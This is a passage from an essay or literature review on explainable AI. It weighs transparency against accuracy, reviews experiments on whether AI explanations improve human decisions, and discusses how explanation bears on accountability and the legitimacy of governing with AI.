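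These substitutes work best for problems that somebody already suspects. A regulator who compares loan approvals by race and sex learns only whether approvals differ by race or sex. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding does not guarantee trust, since anyone who learned of this rule would trust the algorithm less. The example also shows how understanding helps, because anyone reading the rules would immediately spot a problem that few auditors would think to test for.

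### Are people any easier to understand?

Human decision-makers are hard to understand too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues worry that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she may not know what led her to choose it. If we let her pass sentence anyway, it seems inconsistent to reject an algorithm for being opaque.

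Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects an argument with two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks vulnerable even if the first is true, because if judges and algorithms are equally opaque, perhaps both should be more transparent. Scale also matters, because a flaw in a widely used model affects everyone it scores. Judges vary, so a defendant who meets a harsh one may meet a lenient one on appeal.

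Buijsman adds that people's explanations are useful even when imperfect, since colleagues can judge the stated reasons before deciding whether to agree. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against someone who would replace an opaque system with a less accurate official who is just as hard to understand.

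### What an explanation is worth

Decision theory offers a way to measure how much an explanation improves results. Suppose someone has to choose an action a without knowing the true state of the world s, and U(a, s) measures how good the result would be. Before choosing, she could look at some evidence e, such as an explanation of an AI system's output. The value of that information is

V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

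The term before the minus sign is the payoff she can expect if she looks first. To calculate it, we find the payoff from the best action for each thing she might learn, then average those payoffs, weighting each by how likely she is to learn that thing. The term after the minus sign is the payoff she can expect from the best action given what she already knows.

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that V is never negative if the information is free. She can always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway, so choosing the best action for each piece of evidence cannot lower her expected payoff. If nothing she could learn would change her choice, V is zero. The result concerns expected payoffs, so evidence can still mislead her on a particular occasion. It also assumes that she weighs the evidence correctly and that looking at it changes nothing else.

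Real people do not always weigh evidence correctly. For example, an operator might have to make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI system that gets 90 of them right. She follows every output if the system gives no explanations, but if it does, she reverses the outputs that look wrong to her. The table compares two kinds of explanation.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she reverses | 6 | 3 |
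| Correct outputs she reverses | 2 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total | 90 + 6 − 2 = 94 | 90 + 3 − 8 = 85 |
| Right decisions by an ideal agent | 94 | 90 |

The second explanation makes the operator doubt 11 outputs, of which 8 are correct. An ideal agent would know that these outputs are still more likely to be right than wrong, so he would accept all 11. The explanation wouldn't help him, but it makes the operator's decisions worse because she treats weak evidence as strong. Good's theorem therefore cannot show that giving people explanations will improve their decisions.

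The table also treats all errors as equally bad, but even someone who cares only about results has to consider how bad each error is. Suppose the decisions are about cancer, the 11 outputs she reverses all said "no cancer", and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Her reversals catch 3 cancers but lead to 8 unnecessary biopsies. If each unnecessary biopsy counts as 1, the net gain is 3 × 10 − 8 = 22. An ideal agent would now make the same reversals, even though they reduce the number of right decisions from 90 to 85.

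### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually need a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to find out explains what he did, but it does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Post hoc explanations are meant to give something like a motivating reason for an algorithm's output, and Babic and colleagues argue that they generally do not. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without examining the model's inner workings.

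Babic and colleagues compare judging an algorithm's decision to hearing an appeal. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, not whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. Similarly, a patient called Tom who is low in the queue for a kidney does not need to understand the algorithm to ask whether his place is defensible. In their example, fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, come ahead of fifty healthier Black patients in their twenties, including Tom. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, although they consider whether a random draw might do so. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

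Explanations often leave open whether a decision rule is justified. A full account of how an algorithm ranks patients would not settle whether age should count. Vredenburgh likewise wants decision-makers to say why a criterion is a good one, but she also wants people to know the rules. Tom may need both an explanation and a justification, like the loan applicant whose payment was wrongly recorded. If someone entered Tom's age as 72 instead of 27, even an excellent justification for the hospital's policy would not reveal the mistake.

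The comparison with courts has a similar weakness. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. It would matter because it suggests that the judge's stated reasons had nothing to do with her decision. Similarly, a hospital that writes a justification without knowing how its model works can't tell whether the model follows the policy the hospital is defending. The hospital can check the pattern of outcomes, but many different rules could produce the same pattern.

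### Which decisions need explaining?

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. A father can reasonably ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Requiring all AI to be explainable would therefore rule out useful systems for no good reason. One of his examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Another is a program that identifies cancerous moles better than dermatologists do. Dermatologists find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, so he sees no reason to require the program to explain it.

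Robbins still disagrees with those who put accuracy first. He thinks some decisions, such as refusing a loan, need an explanation, and he would not let an opaque model make them, however accurate it was. He also thinks explainable machine learning would not help, because an explanation is useful for checking a decision only if someone already knows which considerations are acceptable, and in that case programmers could write those considerations into ordinary software. Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and admission test scores, and still need machine learning to find the best way to combine them. This is a good reply, and explanations would still be useful in such a case, since the school would want to know that nothing else had influenced the result.

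Robbins (2025) adds in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that an explanation has no further ethical value when people can verify an output independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can check the result. Nobody can verify in the same way that a hiring program picked the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have done better. Robbins thinks explanations would be more useful in cases like hiring if people could trust them, but nobody can check whether current methods describe the model correctly.

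The biopsy example works only for positive results. When the program classifies a mole as harmless, the patient goes home and nobody checks. Robbins's emergency program has the same weakness. He argues that it can't do harm, since a cardiac arrest it misses would have happened anyway, but he acknowledges in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no arrest unless the program detects one. Whether anyone catches an error depends on how people use a system's outputs.

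### The accuracy of the institution

Buijsman's main reply to the accuracy-first view is that, even if only results matter, a model's accuracy can differ from that of the institution using it. Where a person makes the final decision, the number of right decisions is the number of correct outputs she follows plus the number of errors she reverses. With the second explanation in the invented case, that was 82 + 3 = 85. If the staff would have got 87 right by themselves, the institution makes worse decisions with the system, even though the system is more accurate than the staff. Experiments have found that people sometimes ignore systems more accurate than they are and sometimes follow systems too readily.

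Institutions also need to correct their mistakes over time. Some are easy to diagnose without examining how the system works, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. For subtler errors, Buijsman expects that engineers could make more precise fixes if they knew why the system failed. A system that starts out slightly less accurate than another could therefore eventually become the more accurate of the two if people can find and correct its errors.

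The evidence for this reply is incomplete. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He points out that they have also done little to improve people's understanding, so the experiments provide little evidence of how real understanding would affect decisions. That is a fair defence, but it leaves him relying on a few studies with more encouraging results and on the fact that people routinely give reasons when the stakes are high. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, nobody can object to it on the basis of results.

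He gives three examples of the roles he recommends for opaque systems, in which people can still explain the final decision:

- **Sepsis.** The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, and does not say whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors then decide from test results that they know how to interpret.
- **Breast cancer screening.** A Swedish trial replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI system. The system and the remaining radiologist examined each scan independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers.
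- **Health insurance.** A system approves claims that score above a threshold, and the company checks a sample of them. An employee examines every other claim without any help from AI, so someone can explain each rejection.

These arrangements avoid asking a person to approve or overrule a machine's verdict, which people seem to do badly. But the system still has influence. A doctor may never order a test that the system failed to suggest, and Buijsman's sepsis example assumes that doctors keep the skill to notice the omission. The insurance arrangement guarantees an explanation for a rejection, but not for why some customers always have to wait for an employee while others are paid at once. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds the case against autonomous black box systems compelling,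 but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

The dispute matters less if a readable model can be just as accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges developers to use such models for important decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicted rearrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

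In theory, requiring a model to be readable can never increase accuracy, because it only narrows the choice of models. Like Good's reasoning about information, this argument works only if someone can find the best option. Developers have limited data, and a complex model may fit accidental patterns that do not recur. A simpler model can then do equally well or better on new cases.

Buijsman cites several studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate. But readable models are still hard to find for images, so arguments for putting accuracy first are strongest for tasks such as medical imaging. They are much weaker for loans, benefits and sentencing, where the data usually come in tables.

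Even a real gap in accuracy may not force a choice between good results and understanding. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that a formal trade-off between two properties of a model does not directly imply a conflict between the underlying values. Suppose that a hospital can buy an opaque model that gets 90 of 100 cases right or a readable one that gets 88. If doctors follow every output of the opaque model, they will make 90 right decisions. If the readable model lets them correct 5 errors while wrongly overriding 1 correct output, they will make 92. Preferring the more accurate model would then be harmful, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* uses London's phrase against him, suggesting that this preference may itself be a lethal prejudice. To find out which model is better, the hospital would have to do the kind of careful testing London recommends, with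 its own doctors using each model, rather than just compare the models' test scores.

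## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

On average, explanations improve people's decisions very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who received an AI system's prediction with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, by about half a standard deviation. But most of this gain seems to come from the prediction. When the comparison group also saw the prediction, the explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment described below, a gain of that size would mean about one more right decision in a hundred. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haag also found no sign that one type of explanation,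 such as counterfactuals or lists of influential features, worked better than another.

People who make decisions with AI also tend to do worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the two. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of system, found a shortfall of 0.23. In the newer data, AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. However, this finding comes from comparing experiments that used different tasks and systems, and Vaccaro and her colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test.

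### Following too much and too little

People can follow an AI system when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject its advice when it is right (underreliance). Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that both were common. They asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes. They also followed the advice in about 60% of the cases where it was wrong. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice, but no group averaged more than 67%.

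Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice, and they made the right decision two to four percentage points more often. They followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% among those without explanations. But they overrode only 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. People agreed with the advice more often, which raised their scores because the advice was usually right. Telling them that the system was usually right might have raised their scores as much. If the system had usually been wrong, agreeing more often would have made their decisions worse.

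Earlier experiments had shown that each failure is hard to correct. Buijsman describes one by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. The system was 86% accurate, but people kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements and did no better with the advice than without it. Showing people which features had mattered helped somewhat. According to Mishra and colleagues, these explanations led people to adopt more correct advice without making them less likely to override wrong advice.

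Explanations can't help people who don't read them, and people may become less attentive when an AI system is usually right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that the better system had made them less careful. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Nicolas Spatola (2024) tested a chatbot that gave some people direct answers to reasoning problems and others instructions for solving them. People who had got used to direct answers did worse when the chatbot began to make mistakes.

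### When language models explain their own answers

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these explanations affect people's judgement. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, each with an LLM's answer. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation. Explanations led people to accept more of the right answers, but also more of the wrong ones.

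Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the tone of an LLM's explanation matters. Their 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the LLM's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. People followed the LLM more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

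Doctors respond similarly to citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without an LLM. The LLM raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they were much more likely to accept its advice when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the LLM's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw an argument for each answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text an LLM writes while working on a problem), or a summary of the trace. The table shows how often people accepted answers in these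 experiments, first without the added information and then with it.

| Experiment | Added information | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Explanation | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Supporting citation | 34% → 77% | 8% → 65% |
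| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 61% → 75% | 53% → 58% |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 61% → 76% | 53% → 55% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 61% → 68% | 53% → 47% |

The physicians' figures cover only questions on which the LLM disagreed with their own answer, which is why they start so low.

Only the arguments for and against made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because people who saw the reasoning trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw the arguments for and against. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. With 25 people in each group, the experiment is too small to rank the formats.

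### How an explanation raises confidence without improving judgement

An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if it is likelier to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(explanation | right answer) / P(explanation | wrong answer)

If a system is right three times out of four, the odds that any given answer is right are 3 to 1. If it explains every answer equally convincingly, a convincing explanation is as likely to come with a wrong answer as with a right one. The odds therefore stay at 3 to 1, and reading the explanation should not change the reader's confidence.

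In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale. The explanations still raised their confidence, by 0.71 points when the answer was right and 0.55 when it was wrong. With explanations, the share who said they would probably ask a follow-up question about a right answer also fell from 71% to 28%. People seem to stop looking for evidence once a fluent explanation has satisfied their wish for a reason.

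The same formula shows which features of an explanation people should look for. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did, so noticing a contradiction was an excellent reason to reject an answer. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Contradictions made people more careful, but they still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that came with one, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation.

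People can also mistake an uninformative feature for good evidence. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate verdicts on a car, one based on its photographs and the other on its technical details. They had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Relying on agreement is a sensible habit that failed in this artificial setting, since agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside the laboratory. Ignoring the disagreements is harder to justify, because people who find agreement reassuring should also be more cautious when the verdicts conflict.

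### Explanations that people can check

The explanations that improve decisions usually help people check the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports sharply different results for two tasks. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though it had not improved their accuracy.

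In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right, better than the AI itself. The people who saw explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors (47.5% compared with 27.5%). The groups had only 20 people each, but the difference is large. A likely reason is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the text of the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture.

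This fits a theory that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In their experiments with mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups this work with approaches that help users understand an AI system and its reliability. But someone who sees that the AI's path runs into a wall can tell the answer is wrong and may still not know how the system produced it.

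Sources can help in the same way if people use them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to real web pages reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected answers that conflicted with the sources. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. The physicians' citations had the opposite effect, perhaps because they supported the LLM's advice even when it was wrong and so couldn't expose its errors.

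Another approach is to present evidence on several options and let people reach their own conclusion. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared this "evaluative AI" with conventional explanations in a task about reporting illegal online content. The evaluative version reduced the loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong and did not reliably lower accuracy when it was right. But it slowed people down and did not reduce wrongful removals when the AI applied the law too broadly. Examples may help for a similar reason, since similar cases with known outcomes give people something to compare the AI's answer with. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that showing people similar cases improved their performance on two tasks, while highlighting influential features did not.

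### Did the explanations produce understanding?

These results could mean that understanding an AI system does not help people make decisions with it. They could also mean that the explanations gave people little understanding, which is how Buijsman defends his case for explainable AI. Most of the experiments cannot show which is true because they measured decisions and not understanding. To keep the studies comparable, Haag's meta-analysis excluded 15 articles in which participants had to predict what a model would do, which is one of the most direct tests of whether someone understands it.

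LLM explanations are an especially poor test of whether understanding an AI system improves decisions. Kim and colleagues note that these explanations give reasons for thinking an answer is correct and do not necessarily reflect how the model reached it. Someone could therefore understand an explanation fully and learn nothing about the system.

Asking people whether they understand doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues had participants rate their understanding on a five-point scale. Those who saw LLM explanations gave similar average ratings for the visual puzzles (4.10) and the logic questions (4.40). Yet the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the puzzles and a large difference on the logic questions.

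A few studies have tested understanding directly. David Martens and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to turn the numerical output of SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, into short stories. According to Marusich and colleagues, people who read the stories tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw output, but they agreed with its decisions no more or less often. This is only weak evidence that understanding doesn't improve decisions, because people could agree with the model just as often overall while choosing better when to agree.

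In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found evidence that explanations don't always help. Their participants estimated apartment prices using a model's predictions. Some could see how the model calculated them, and others could not. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, so they did understand it better. But people who saw transparent models were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overwhelmed them.

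To catch a model's errors, people therefore need to know something about the subject as well as how the model works, and they need enough time and attention to check the model against what they know. Someone with no medical knowledge could read a model like the pneumonia one described earlier and see nothing wrong with how it treated asthma.

Experience with the system may supply some of this missing knowledge, because people who see how their decisions turn out can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions had been right. When people received explanations without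 feedback, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31 standard deviations). When they received both, it tended to do better (+0.30), although the result was also consistent with no effect.

The pattern is promising, but none of those studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, yet explanations still made no significant difference to accuracy. Perhaps twenty decisions were too few, or the explanations contained nothing participants could learn from. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) created better conditions for learning by using a readable model with systematic errors that people could identify and correct. The 42 participants significantly outperformed the model. Both groups received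 help with the model's explanations, one from a chatbot and the other from a set of questions and answers, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done without that help.

### Doctors, judges and officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, recruited online and paid a few dollars for a short session. Such experiments can show that explanations sometimes persuade people without informing them. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for someone who has trained for years and will be held accountable for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

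Professionals can compare an explanation with what they already know, but this does not always protect them from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Professionals also sometimes lack firm knowledge of their own. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of complex cases.

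How much explanations help also depends on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experienced clinicians did not benefit significantly. The same paper describes a study of radiologists by Prinster and colleagues, in which explanations that pointed to features of the case at hand improved accuracy more than explanations based on typical examples. These studies give hospitals some evidence to use, but they don't support a general rule.

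There is less evidence about judges. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) used the records of real defendants, but the 559 people who estimated the defendants' risk of committing another crime before trial were online workers. Some saw only a model's risk score. Others also saw the factors behind it, or counterfactuals showing what would have changed it. Each type of explanation had some benefits, but neither improved the accuracy, fairness and reliability of people's predictions all at once. Judges know far more about the law than these participants, but they may not be better at forecasting crime. They also get little of the feedback that might teach them when to trust the score, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns what he would have done if released. Benefits officials are in a similar position, since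 they may hear about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals.

Laboratory experiments may understate overreliance. Researchers need errors to study, so they often choose cases where the AI is wrong a quarter to a half of the time. An official whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases has much less reason to stay alert, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were already making less effort when the AI was 85% accurate.

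## Does understanding help hold those who use AI to account?

When a benefits official wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant does not appeal, somebody else has to find the mistake and be able to do something about it. Accountability is meant to provide this by making people who use power answer to others, who can judge and sanction them. The political scientist Mark Bovens breaks it into steps in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor, such as a welfare agency, explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

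Each step requires somebody to understand something different. To give an account, the agency has to know what its system did and which of its staff or suppliers made the choices behind it. To judge the agency, the forum needs a standard and a way to check whether the account is true. To impose consequences, the forum has to know who was responsible, and it also needs power, which understanding can't supply. A court can order an agency to pay compensation without knowing anything about neural networks. None of this can start until somebody outside the agency knows that it used an AI system.

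Explanations can even make it harder to assign blame. Jeong, Cha and their co-authors (2022) suggest that people may come to blame a system that gives post hoc explanations, which obscures its developers' responsibility. Nobody can fine or dismiss a model, so if a bank's account ends with "the model gave most weight to missed payments", the regulator still has to ask who chose the model and who decided what it should predict.

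### Why governing with AI calls for public explanation

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who govern others through AI must be able to explain how they do it. He defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. AI can concentrate this power. People could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. Now the head of the company that sells the COMPAS risk score can do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Private companies can also govern, such as when social media platforms decide which posts to remove.

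Lazar thinks we should ask three things about any such power: what it is for, how its holders exercise it, and who they are. Good results address only the first question, so they aren't enough to justify a dictator's rule, however wise and kind the dictator is. Those who govern should also have democratic authorisation and follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people challenge decisions. Lazar adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether the power meets all these standards.

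Lazar's reason is partly instrumental, since citizens can't enforce limits on power if they can't tell when officials exceed them. But he also thinks publicity is part of what makes power legitimate. He imagines a town whose residents agree to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. The computer did pick him, but neither of you can prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

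If two governments make the same decisions by the same proper procedures, but only one lets its citizens find this out, Lazar thinks the other falls short. The constable is a persuasive example, but he may be a special case. His authority consists largely in giving people a reason to obey him, and he can hardly do that if they have no reason to believe him. If election officials count the votes correctly and then burn the ballots before anyone can check, they have wronged the voters, but the winner did get the most votes, and it is less clear that she lacks the right to govern. Lazar can settle for a weaker conclusion because he thinks legitimacy comes in degrees. A secretive government that follows the rules would then be less legitimate than an open one, which is enough to give it a duty to explain itself.

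Lazar holds that governments and companies owe this duty mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. He regards his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's, which concerns individuals' informed self-advocacy. It also demands something different. An agency need not explain every decision, but it must be able to do so if asked. It can pitch its explanations at a reasonably competent citizen, and it need not give a technical account of how an inscrutable model works. It does have to explain:

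- which rules it applied, and whether anyone changed them to suit the computer
- what data the developers trained the model on
- whether a tiny change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between equally good models, would have reversed the decision
- which people contributed to the outcome, and who authorised them to do so.

Online copyright shows why authorisation matters. Governments have left much of the enforcement to platforms, which are usually immune from liability if they promptly remove pirated material. The platforms therefore build algorithms that remove too much. Lazar says they are in effect rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do. A record of who set an algorithm's thresholds and why might reveal this, but an explanation of its mathematics wouldn't. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary people must be able to understand the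 framework that governs an AI system, but that nobody needs to dissect every output.

Lazar replies to those who put accuracy first that their medical examples are unusual. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. People often have none of these assurances when a government or a platform uses AI to govern them. Lazar also denies that a justification would be enough, because an official might show that a decision was good without showing how he reached it or whether he had the authority to make it.

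### Dependence on the state and on experts

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the two most popular kinds of explanation may give those who govern more power over people, although explanations are supposed to do the reverse. A counterfactual explanation helps someone get what she wants, but it also gives the state more power over her. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses counterfactuals to tell parents how to keep their child. The advice might be to arrive on time for appointments, but it might also be to give up alcohol or move house. With so much at stake, the parents have little choice but to comply, and they can't ask why moving would help, because a counterfactual doesn't include the reasons.

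Somebody also has to choose which counterfactual to give the parents. The agency is paternalistic if it chooses the one it thinks best for the family, but it may be ignoring what the family cares about if it chooses the one that requires the smallest change. Parents who comply also make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes it harder to argue for reform. Pamuk acknowledges that human caseworkers set conditions too, but parents can argue with a caseworker, whose conditions are more likely to make sense to them.

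However, much of this dependence comes from the state's power to take the child, not from the explanation. Parents depend on the agency even more when it tells them nothing. Pamuk herself accepts that people can achieve more with a correct counterfactual. Her argument is a good reason not to let counterfactuals replace scrutiny of the rules, but not a reason to withhold counterfactuals.

The other approach is technical transparency, which means disclosing how a model works and which inputs influenced its outputs. Pamuk thinks this gives the public too much technical detail and too little help interpreting it, so people depend on experts to translate. Government officials often depend on experts too, because they don't understand the systems they use, and they frequently hire these experts from the companies that built the systems. The experts have their own interests and can choose what to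 simplify or leave out, so the public then has to find a way to hold them accountable too.

Pamuk proposes instead what she calls a system-level justification. Officials would explain in public why they set up the system to pursue a particular goal, how and how well the developers trained it to do so, and who gains and who loses from its use. People could judge that explanation even if the link between inputs and outputs remained as puzzling as before.

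Pamuk also disagrees with Lazar about the standard of judgement. Drawing on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, she distinguishes between two kinds of accountability. In forensic accountability, someone impartially assesses conduct against established norms, as a court does. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to the people it acts for, who decide what standards to apply. Pamuk classes Lazar's account as forensic, which she thinks suits systems that only apply existing law. But she argues that machine learning systems make new rules that create winners and losers, much as a budget does, so citizens should be able to reject such a system as unfair even if it is legal.

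### Student visas and exam grades

In March 2025, the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke". An AI tool would search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and the State Department would revoke the visas of those the tool identified. News organisations reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. According to Pamuk, the government showed the students no evidence and did not explain how it was using AI.

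Pamuk considers what each kind of explanation might have added. A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted the phrase "from the river to the sea". Other students would learn to censor themselves, but nobody would learn whether the policy was defensible. Technical disclosure might produce a list of phrases that the tool weighted heavily. If the list included verses from the Quran, people would suspect bias. They would need experts to find out whether the tool took account of context, and even the experts might not be able to tell.

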